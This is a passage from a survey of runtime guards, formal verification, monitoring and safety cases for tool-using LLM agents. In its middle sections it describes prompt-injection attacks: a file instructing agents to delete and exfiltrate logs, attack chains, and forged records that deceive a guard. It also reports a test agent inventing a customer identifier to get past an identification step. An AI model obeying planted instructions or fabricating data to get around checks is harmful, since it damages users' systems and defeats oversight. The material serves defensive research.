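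These estimates had no formal guarantee. Keeping the error within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would have taken at least 185 recorded runs for driving and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks, but the study used 30 per scenario or task. The estimates also describe only one agent's behavior, so anyone who changed the model would need new recordings.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids that last problem. A guard, called a shield, lists the actions the agent may take in each state. The method uses logs to learn how the environment responds to each tool call, and assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous action the shield permits. For any model behind the shield, the certificate gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the probability of irreversible harm within *T* steps.

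The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest chance of harm within *k* more steps from state *s*. With no steps left, it is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 otherwise. Before that,

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum is over the possible next states *s*′, and the maximum is over every permitted action *a* and all probabilities *P* that the logs can't rule out.

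The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- The yes-or-no facts include everything in the history that affects what an action will do.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.
- The agent can always stop safely.
- Engineers know every possible result of each call, though not how likely it is. Listing an impossible result only makes the limit less precise, but leaving out a possible one invalidates the certificate.

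Before looking at the logs, engineers must also decide how many log entries to use for each action. If an action has too few entries, any of the listed results could have a probability of 1 in the calculation.

Even a long clean record gives a loose limit when a permitted call could cause harm directly. Suppose a call has one harmless result and one harmful one, and 1,000 log entries contain no harm. If the certificate covers ten combinations of state and action at 95% confidence, it has to allow for a chance of harm per call of

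½ √((2/1000) × ln(2 × 10/0.05)) ≈ 5.5%.

Over ten such calls, the limit rises to 43%. The rule of three would give a limit of only 0.3% per call. The certificate's limit is higher mainly because it uses an inequality that is imprecise for rare events. In practice, a low limit therefore comes largely from forbidding actions that could lead to harm.

Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using logs of 4,000 tasks by a careful agent that had never done anything dangerous. A simpler method, which treated events missing from the logs as impossible, certified zero risk, but an agent designed to cause harm succeeded every time. The same agent never succeeded against their shield, which forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and action. They then ran seven agents, six of them using small language models, for 150 tasks each. In 39 of the 150, a file contained instructions to delete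 important logs and email them out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its tasks without the shield. No agent caused harm in the 1,050 tasks run with the shield, each limited to ten tool calls.

The first assumption is the hardest to establish. When the researchers removed the fact recording whether the agent had received confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission. But passing the test does not prove that a set of facts is sufficient.

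### What the guarantees leave to trust

| System | Guarantee | Number of steps | What people still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ray's guard for the cap and revocation | No violation, whatever the model proposes | Any number | The clock, the totals and the record of revocation |
| AgentSpec | A check runs before each matching action, with no proof that the check is right | One action at a time | The code of the check |
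| Agent-C | Every tool call satisfies the formal rules | Any number | The databases, the solver and the rules |
| VeriGuard | The checking function meets its contract | One decision at a time | The contract, and the model that reads the arguments |
| Agentproof | No path through the workflow breaks the rule | Any number | The labels on the steps, and that the workflow stays the same |
| ProbGuard | None in the tests, only an estimate of the risk | The rest of the run | The recorded runs and the choice of facts |
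| Reachability certificates | An upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm | A fixed number, 10 or 16 in the tests | The choice of facts and the lists of possible results |

A guard that keeps a correct running total guarantees a rule like the cap for a run of any length. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short periods, which is too pessimistic for such rules but a fair description of many existing systems. None of the systems in the table guarantees that the agent will complete its task.

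All the guards rely on accurate descriptions of the tools. If a tool called "get_invoice" also emails a copy to the supplier, a guard that treats it as read-only will allow it after the user has revoked access. A tool that runs arbitrary code with an internet connection is worse, because the agent may be able to contact the bank without going through the guard.

The records have to be current as well. If the assistant proposes two transfers of 300 dollars to the same recipient at the same moment, the guard might check both against a total of zero and allow 600 dollars despite a 500-dollar cap. To prevent this, the guard has to check and update the total in one uninterrupted operation.

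In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that VeriGuard and Agent-C cover the user's intentions and the rules, but not whether the surroundings are suitable or the action is physically possible. In their example, a care robot has a valid plan to visit Room 15, but the room is closed for a clinical procedure. Checking the plan against the rules could not have revealed the closure, so they propose separate checks of the surroundings and of the robot's movements. Software agents face a similar problem when an approved list goes out of date.

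## Do runtime guards make an agent's work both safe and useful?

A runtime guard can stop every forbidden transfer and still leave the user's invoices unpaid. To find out whether an agent does its work properly, researchers measure the safe success rate (SSR), the share of tasks it completes correctly without breaking a rule. For *n* tasks,

SSR = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *v*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task *i* and 0 if not, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if it broke any rule along the way. A task that ends well after a violation therefore counts for nothing.

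Suppose the payments assistant receives 100 batches of invoices. Without a guard, it settles 70 of them but breaks a rule in 30 of those. Engineers then add a guard that blocks every violation and nothing else.

| Batches | No guard | Guard, and the assistant gives up when blocked | Guard, and the assistant finds a permitted way half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled, no rule broken | 40 | 40 | 55 |
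| Settled, rule broken | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Not settled | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Safe success rate | 40% | 40% | 55% |

The guard works perfectly in the last two columns, but safe success improves only if the assistant can find another way to do the job. If the guard also blocked permitted actions, some of the 40 good batches would fail too.

A success rate that counts only task completion can hide unsafe behaviour. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of workspace agents, 97% of the 4,461 unsafe runs still completed the task. A model that is good at recognising unsafe actions one at a time may also still produce unsafe plans. In *CAPSafe* (2026), which tests planning for robots and other embodied agents, Qwen3-32B was the best model at judging single actions, but its safety rate for whole plans was only 52%.

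### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking each action leads to safe success. They used τ-bench, the simulated airline and shop on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times in each of three designs, a total of 2,970 episodes.

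- **Tool-calling:** the model's actions take effect immediately.
- **Triad:** the same model plans, acts and verifies each action, with a different prompt for each role. The verifier can reject an action and explain why.
- **Triad-Safety:** this is Triad with the airline's or shop's rules added to the verifier's prompt.

A task succeeded if the database ended in the expected state. A script then searched each episode for violations, such as changing data before identifying the customer, making an irreversible change without the customer's consent, or using an identifier the model had invented. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the safe success rate.

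| Model and tasks | Tool-calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 settings. But it was already very low without a verifier, and adding one never reduced it. The "tax" was mainly extra computation, since designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's average airline episode grew from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens under Triad-Safety.

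The verifier nevertheless seemed to be good at its job. When GPT-OSS-20B worked on retail tasks, it intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe this as a share of episodes, but its results section counts individual proposals, which is a much weaker achievement. If a verifier catches each forbidden proposal with a probability of 94%, independently of the others, and an agent makes ten in one episode, the chance that at least one gets through is

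1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

Even this doesn't explain why almost no retail episode was both successful and clean. The script found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. In one tool-calling episode, the simulated customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the shop's software accepted it. A verifier would probably have allowed this search too, because it was prompted to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The 94.1% is unlikely to include such searches.

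The study is better evidence about asking a language model to check itself than about formal guards. The verifier was the same model as the agent, with the rules added to its prompt, so it was likely to miss the same things. A separate model trained as a guard can do better, though not perfectly. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time when the agent had the policy and had to enforce it on itself, and 8.2% of the time with a specially trained guard.

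Triad and Triad-Safety also accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, which would defeat the purpose of a real guard. This made little difference, because only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier reached that point. Counting all 28 as failures would have changed the success rate in just one setting, by about 0.3 percentage points.

Sah and colleagues conclude that verifiers identify violations well but agents recover poorly from rejections. The models were weak, however, so it is hard to tell how much of their failure came from poor recovery. Under Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in about 21% of the airline episodes in which something had blocked it, compared with 23% of all its airline episodes. Across both designs with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% in episodes with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% in those with rejections only, and 7.7% in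 those with both. Allowing more turns helped little. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success rate by two percentage points, and extending it to 80 brought no further increase.

### Why Agent-C did better

Kamath and colleagues got a much more encouraging result on the same number of airline and retail tasks. To measure usefulness, they count only tasks that the agent completes within the rules, so their measure is a safe success rate.

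| Model | Retail, no guard | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no guard | Airline, Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Larger models can't be the reason for the difference, because Qwen3-8B gained the most and is smaller than either model in the verifier tax study. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which broke fewer rules to begin with, gained less.

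The checker is a more likely explanation. Agent-C checks its formal rules against the shop's own database, so an invented customer name is of little use. If the model runs out of attempts to write a permitted call, the system returns an error rather than accepting the last proposal.

The two sets of figures still aren't directly comparable. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the customer, while the verifier tax study used a model with only 7 billion parameters, which may have made the conversations harder to complete. Kamath and colleagues also count something as a violation only if their formal rules forbid it.

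The Agent-C tests allow a fairer comparison because they changed the guard while keeping the tasks, the customer and the scoring the same. With Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, safe success was 25.5% without a guard. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the actions, lowered it to 9.6%. AgentSpec's handwritten checks raised it to 37.4%, and Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. DynaGuard lowered safe success on retail tasks for all three open models, but on airline tasks it helped two of them and made almost no difference to the third. AgentSpec beat Agent-C by about three points on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B.

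How Agent-C gets a replacement call also matters, but less. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the safe success rate was 36.5% when the model generated a whole new call and 42.1% when it changed only the faulty part, which also used fewer tokens. Agent-C also slows the agent down, raising the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### When blocking an action saves the task

Blocking an agent's action can help it complete a task, partly because of how τ-bench scores the result. If the agent cancels a ticket against the airline's rules, the database ends in the wrong state and the task fails. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this effect with small Python checks on a tool's arguments and the database, so the guard doesn't have to be elaborate.

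One of the few clear recoveries in the verifier tax study shows how this happens. A customer wanted a full refund and insisted that he had booked ten hours earlier, but the airline's record showed that more than 24 hours had passed. The agent was about to issue the refund when the verifier rejected it. The agent then explained the rule and transferred the customer to a person, which was the correct outcome.

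Other guards have produced smaller or mixed effects on τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark. A guard in *NOMOS* (2026) improved success on airline tasks, while success on retail tasks fell slightly. The transcripts suggest that the guard did not cause the retail failures. The shop allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changed the items first could no longer change the address.

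In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard whose decision procedure they had proved correct in Lean. The guard let through no call that the formal policy forbade. Across five Qwen models, the task success rate was 72.7% without the guard and 68.9% when the guard only refused forbidden calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop from the unguarded rate. Explaining refusals is therefore probably worth the small extra effort.

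In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent must write a plan with every step and branch before it uses any tool, and a program verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. For example, one plan for cancelling a flight included steps to look up the reservation and check when the customer had booked, but no step to check whether the customer had already flown. The verifier can reject such a plan before the agent cancels anything.

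A guard still checks each call, because the agent may depart from its plan. If the guard blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to decide what to do next. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria allowed no violations of its formal rules, and its average task success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. The approach suits work with standard procedures, such as refunds and cancellations. It would be harder to use for jobs where each supplier's reply could change what needs doing.

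Guards reduce an agent's usefulness far more when ordinary work looks like an attack. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of that loss came from the permissions rather than a fault in the guard. In the telecom tasks, where ordinary work required no changes to data, its success rate stayed the same.

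*NOMOS* reports losses of up to 76 percentage points on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The payments assistant has the same difficulty, since paying a real invoice can involve the same types of action as paying a fraudulent one.

### A rule about history needs a history

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how serious this difficulty is by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, a temporal logic monitor that can handle data and time limits. The runs came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one.

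They wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before a particular type of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. With ◆ for "at some earlier moment", the rule about money is

□(transfer → ◆approved).

| Recorded runs | Share flagged by at least one rule |
| --- | --- |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) |
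| STAC attack chains | 71.8% (347 of 483) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks | 97.4% |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo's banking tasks | 79.2% |

This study did not block any live agents, so the 29.3% is the share of harmless runs that a guard might have interrupted, not the share that would have failed. Two other monitors, including one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly, so the problem was not specific to MonPoly.

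The problem lay in the records, because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the model in the study, contained an approval. In these tests the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so the agent cannot ask for approval. Since "approved" is always false, the rule above flags every transfer, and a simple list of forbidden words would do as well. The effect is worst in banking, where moving money is both the usual attack and the usual task. Neither collection records times, so rules such as "the approval must be less than a day old" could not be tested on them.

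Approvals are not inherently hard to record. In τ-bench, where the agent and the customer talk to each other, Kekatos and colleagues found a clear approval before a change to the database in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. They couldn't measure attack detection there because τ-bench contains no labelled attacks.

They suggest using the general rules to select runs for people to review, rather than to block actions. Reviewing those runs could still be a lot of work if attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 runs were successful attacks, then at the measured rates the rules would flag about 70 attacks and 29,300 harmless runs, so only about one alert in 420 would be real.

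More informative records make better rules possible. In one harmless banking run and one attack, the agent makes the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The supplier in the harmless run appears in the past transactions, whereas the payee's account number in the attack appears only in an email. A rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has no earlier transactions can distinguish the two runs. Compared with the general rule about money, this rule flagged fewer harmless banking runs (24%, down from 44%) but also fewer successful attacks (70%, down from 79%).

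The improvement depends on where the guard gets its facts. If an attacker can write something that the guard treats as a transaction record, the attacker can make any payee look familiar. A guard must therefore take its facts from sources the attacker can't write to, such as the bank's reply to a lookup the agent really made. When Kekatos and colleagues added that requirement, it stopped all the forgeries they tried and left detection and false alarms unchanged. An attacker who controls the bank's replies could still deceive the guard.

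### How reliable are these numbers?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a system from medicine that rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. No claim was rated high, two were moderate, and seven were very low, a grade that means larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The seven include the verifier tax and the 100% conformance of guards such as Agent-C. They were rated very low mainly because they rest on one or two studies in narrow settings and no independent team has replicated them.

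The rating suits the verifier tax well, but the reviewers' claim that enforcement reduces safe success goes further than the results. Safe success was no lower with a verifier than without one in any of the model and task combinations. The review also has weaknesses, because a single person selected the studies and the original search missed ten eligible ones that a later check found.

A very low rating matters less for the 100% figure, because any guard that works correctly should reach 100%. The uncertainty is whether the rules and records are right, and a conformance score computed from those same rules can't show that.

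Only experiments can show how much useful work an agent still does under a guard, and the results vary widely. Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's safe success on retail tasks by 31 percentage points, while the guard in *NOMOS* lowered scores on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by up to 76 points. LeanGuard and Soteria, which appeared after the review's main search in May 2026, support the view that a formal guard need not severely impair customer-service work. But customer service has unusually clear written rules, so these results may not carry over to other work. To learn how a guard affects a payments assistant, an operator has to measure the assistant's safe success rate on real invoices with and without the guard.

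## How are proof, testing and monitoring combined for one agent?

A proof that a guard is correct and a measurement of the agent's safe success rate are two kinds of evidence about the same agent. If they conflict, at least one is wrong, and finding out which is often the most useful part of the work.

### Three answers to one question

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which engineers check the same requirement by model checking, simulation and physical experiment. They treat any disagreement between the results as a sign of an error in a model, a test or the requirement itself.

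The researchers tried this on BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out, and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for use in a factory, or 60% for a research laboratory. In the experiment, the robot attempted 100 handovers to ten volunteers.

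| Method | First answer | What the researchers changed | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | 100% | Added dropped legs and software crashes, and let a sensor fail for a whole handover | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% | Replaced default physical values, and made the sensors fail about as often as the real ones | 87.8% |
| Experiment | 88% | Nothing | 88% |

With only the first model, the team would have judged the robot good enough for a factory. That model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the leg, which the researchers hadn't considered until they saw it happen in the simulator. Their automatic test also left this out, because it began only after the handover had passed the sensor checks. The simulator was inaccurate too, since the simulated robot dropped the leg in about 20% of runs, while the real one did so in three of 100 trials.

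Another error survived when the researchers put the measured sensor failure rates into the formal model, which still gave almost 100%. The modelled robot could take new readings until it timed out after 100 seconds, and each reading had a fresh chance of being right. The measured rates applied to whole handovers. When a volunteer pulled too gently, for instance, the robot could miss the pull throughout. The researchers changed the model so that each sensor worked or failed once per handover, and added the other failures:

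(1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.031) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 88.0%.

The four factors cover a missed pull, a missed hand position, a dropped leg and a software crash. The crash occurred in one of 500 simulated runs, when the robot's program failed to connect to its motion planner in time. If the real rate is one in 500, there is an 82% chance that the crash would not occur in an experiment with 100 handovers. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the crash may have been a quirk of the simulator.

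The final agreement is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The researchers adjusted the simulator until its failure rates resembled those in the experiment, and copied most of those rates into the formal model. All three figures are therefore based largely on one set of 100 handovers, which alone puts the success rate between about 80% and 94%. That range is enough to reject the robot for the factory if the handovers were independent, but they may not have been, because one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures.

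The other requirements produced conflicting results that the team left unresolved. One required the robot to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. The robot passed all 446 simulated tests but only 88 of 98 real ones, because the simulator's test counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported it. The robot also broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 real trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones. The model checker couldn't examine this requirement because the formal model didn't include speeds.

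Methods can also agree because they all miss the same failure. The model checker gave a probability of 1 that the robot never releases the leg to someone who isn't ready, but in the model the person always cooperated and the sensors never reported readiness by mistake. The experiment didn't test this requirement because every volunteer was ready in every trial. The simulation tested it in 53 runs without a violation, but it also relied on the sensor readings to determine who was ready. None of the three methods showed what happens when a sensor wrongly reports that someone has hold of the leg.

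### Different layers need different evidence

Engineers can also divide the system and choose methods for each part. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) propose three layers.

| Layer | Job | Equivalent in flying | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactions | Respond continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot | Simulation, testing and proofs about continuous motion |
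| Rules | Follow explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, code analysis, monitoring and testing |
| Principles | Decide what to do when the rules don't fit | Airmanship | Model checking if the reasoning is explicit, otherwise difficult scenarios |

The principles layer determines when the agent should break a rule. Suppose a drone is going to crash and can reach only a populated area or an empty one that it is forbidden to enter. It should enter the forbidden area and tell air traffic control. Engineers can verify that priority if it is written explicitly in the program.

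Fisher and colleagues suggest working out what to check by starting with how people qualify for the same job. Some human exams need replacing, since software can memorise a rulebook without being able to apply it. Engineers also have to specify abilities that no examiner tests. For example, a human pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but an autonomous aircraft needs a way to detect it. The specification should also include the expected workload, because an air traffic system could otherwise keep aircraft apart by grounding them all.

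The framework assumes that engineers can tell the layers apart. In an LLM agent, one model may apply a rule and decide on an exception in the same step, so engineers have to move the rules into separate code before they can check them separately. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) describes NeuroStrata, a design for drones and vehicles that makes this kind of separation. Neural networks interpret sensor data, and symbolic rules constrain the decisions. In one application, a language model drafts safety rules for choosing a drone's landing site, people review them, and a logic program applies them. The neural parts still need statistical evidence, as Lei Ma said of large models in general at the same meeting.

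### Checking the whole system

Even good evidence about every layer doesn't show that the layers work together. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) argue that simulation and testing are the only feasible ways to validate a whole autonomous system, because the number of agents and objects around it keeps changing and nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the result. Listing hazards in advance doesn't work well either, and they cite one catalogue for driverless vehicles that already has 176 types.

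They also criticize how companies use simulation. A low accident rate per simulated mile is weak evidence of safety, because engineers may learn less from a million miles on an empty road than from one difficult junction. They want testers to define which situations matter and show how many of those the tests cover. For example, three cars following one another in a lane might count as the same situation across a range of similar speeds. Grouping cases this way reduces the number of tests, but a neural network may not behave the same way across the whole group.

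Sifakis and Harel's "only" is too strong for a property that one component can enforce. If every transfer has to pass through a correct guard with accurate records, the proof about the daily cap covers the whole payments assistant. For broader questions, such as whether a driverless car copes with a busy city, they are probably right.

Monitoring is also recommended for hazards that nobody predicted. A trusted monitor watches the main system and hands control to a simpler, trusted system when something goes wrong. It has to switch while there is still time to prevent harm. A car's monitor, for example, has to act before the gap ahead becomes shorter than the braking distance.

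### Certification in stages

An approval can start with situations that engineers understand and grow as evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that regulators approve particular combinations of use and context, and keep revising the list. There are three stages:

1. **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or a mathematical model, while changes to the design are still cheap.
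2. **Transitional testing** puts the system into real conditions under close control. Testers deliberately choose hard cases to find out where it fails.
3. **Confirmatory testing** lets people use the system for its approved purposes while engineers monitor it. This can reveal that it does what its designers intended but not what its users want.

In one example, a delivery drone that loses its radio connection must land wherever it is, possibly on a delivery robot. The connection is more reliable in a suburb than among tall concrete buildings, so a regulator could approve suburban flights first and allow city flights only if the drone lands on designated roofs. A formal model can represent the chance of losing the connection as an unknown, which engineers replace with measurements from each place.

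Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to drug approval, which also moves from small trials to wider use. Utah's acne pilot follows a similar pattern, with doctors checking less as cases accumulate. The drug comparison is weaker for LLM agents, because a drug keeps the same formula after approval, while a developer may replace an agent's language model every few months. Agents can move through the stages in either direction, so a regulator could send an updated agent back to an earlier one. It is hard to decide how far back to send it, because an update can change any behaviour.

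### How a safety case joins the evidence

Someone still has to explain why all this evidence justifies a decision, which is the purpose of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this tank will not overflow", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A proof shows that the level stays within its limit if the sensor is one step behind. Measurements show that the sensor is one step behind, and an inspection of the wiring shows that nothing else can start the pump. Without the inspection, the proof is still correct, but the case does not fully support the original claim, because something else might start the pump.

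*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first two are closest to what engineers already do with guards and restricted tools. The third needs evidence about how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to cause harm, which is much harder to get.

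AI companies have begun to use safety cases but are still working out what one should contain. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, the company has introduced them and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test that isolation. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A safety case built on these measures would combine prevention, testing and monitoring, but it would have to rely mainly on the isolation, because an agent can take many actions in 35 seconds.

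Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its dangerous-capability thresholds.

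### Confirmation bias

The main criticism of safety cases, which Nancy Leveson made in 2011, is that they invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its recent safety case had failed to recognise the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

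Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Some later methods build this into the safety case by requiring its writers to record and answer each reason the argument might fail. For the tank, one such reason would be that the sensor might stick. As another safeguard, Webster and colleagues point to a 2011 proposal by Hawkins and co-workers to separate the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the evidence deserves confidence. In the BERT 2 study, the first model checking result would have looked excellent in the safety argument, but in the confidence argument the researchers would have had to defend a model in which the robot never dropped anything.

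Defenders also reply that other methods are open to bias too, since a tester can choose easy tests and an engineer can prove a convenient property. A written case at least lets critics see where the reasoning is weak, provided they are independent and can read it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore advises companies to share what they learn and governments to support outside reviewers. These replies are convincing about what a safety case can be, but a developer that writes its own case, chooses the reviewers and has a release date to meet could still repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case.

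### A supervisor for chemical tanks

Suppose an LLM agent supervises a plant that fills tanks with acid beside a river. It decides which tank to fill next, handles faults and reports to the manager. It can ask to run a pump, but an interlock, a small runtime guard, allows pumping only while the tank's sensor reads below 2. As in the original tank proof, the sensor should be one step behind the actual level, and the tank spills at level 4.

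| Requirement | Main check | Reason | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No spill | Proof about the interlock | The rule is short and precise, and nobody can undo a spill | A slow sensor, or another way to start the pump |
| Correct sensor timing | Testing before use, then monitoring | Timing is a fact about a device, and it can change with age | A delay that the monitor misses |
| Sensible scheduling | Testing in simulation, using past orders | Nobody can fully define "sensible", but a manager can recognise a bad schedule | Orders unlike any in the past |
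| Honest reports | Monitoring by a program that compares each figure with the interlock's log | The agent can't change the log | A misleading explanation of true figures |
| Recovery from faults | Human approval before a pump restarts | Faults are rare, and a stopped pump gives people time to think | Approval out of habit or based on false information |

The proof barely changes when a language model replaces the simple agent. If the model can send a pump request or leave the pump off at any moment, and people can draw from the tank, the system can still reach only the same ten safe states. The proof would also hold for an agent that never filled a tank, so scheduling needs its own tests.

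A second program can monitor the sensor's timing. If the outlet stays closed while the pump runs, the level rises by one at each pumping step, and the reading should rise by one a step later. If it doesn't, the program stops the pump. If the sensor were two steps behind, a tank that started empty would stop filling at level 2 instead of spilling.

Engineers can estimate how much this protection is worth. Suppose they see no late readings in 3,000 independent test fills. By the rule of three, a late reading affects at most one fill in 1,000. They then delay the sensor on purpose 300 times, and the monitor catches every delay, so it misses at most 1%. If late readings are the only cause of spills, the chance of a spill per fill is at most

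1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Each bound has 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. With ten fills a day, this allows one spill in about 27 years. If the owner accepts only one in 5,000 years, the plant also needs a separate shut-off with its own sensor and valve, which may fail in at most

27/5,000 ≈ 0.5%

of emergencies. That is within the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, provided the shut-off's faults are independent of the first sensor's. More testing could reduce the bound further, but it wouldn't protect against a pump that keeps running after the interlock switches it off. The separate valve would.

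The person who approves a restart should see the interlock's readings as well as the agent's account of the fault. The plant can also introduce the agent in stages, first in a simulator, then with water in the real tanks, and finally with acid while an operator is on duty.

### If the worst outcome is a late delivery

Now suppose the tanks hold water and any overflow runs into a drain. The worst outcome is that a customer's delivery arrives late.

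The plant can drop the separate shut-off, the 3,000 test fills and the 300 deliberate delays. An afternoon with the real pump is enough to set the interlock sensibly. The plant no longer needs the proof either, but a team that already has the model may as well keep the proof, since checking ten states takes almost no time.

The requirement for human approval before a restart should probably be removed too. Waiting for a person was safe with acid, but with water, a pump that stops at midnight and stays off until eight in the morning may cause the late delivery. The agent can restart the pump and record what it did.

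The plant still needs the scheduling tests, because bad scheduling now causes the main harm. If the manager accepts one late delivery in 100, about 300 independent simulated orders with none late would support that target. A simple monitor can also warn the manager when a tank is unlikely to be full by its deadline, early enough to call the customer. The plant should also keep the check on reports, since it costs little and the manager won't know to call if the agent reports a half-empty tank as full.
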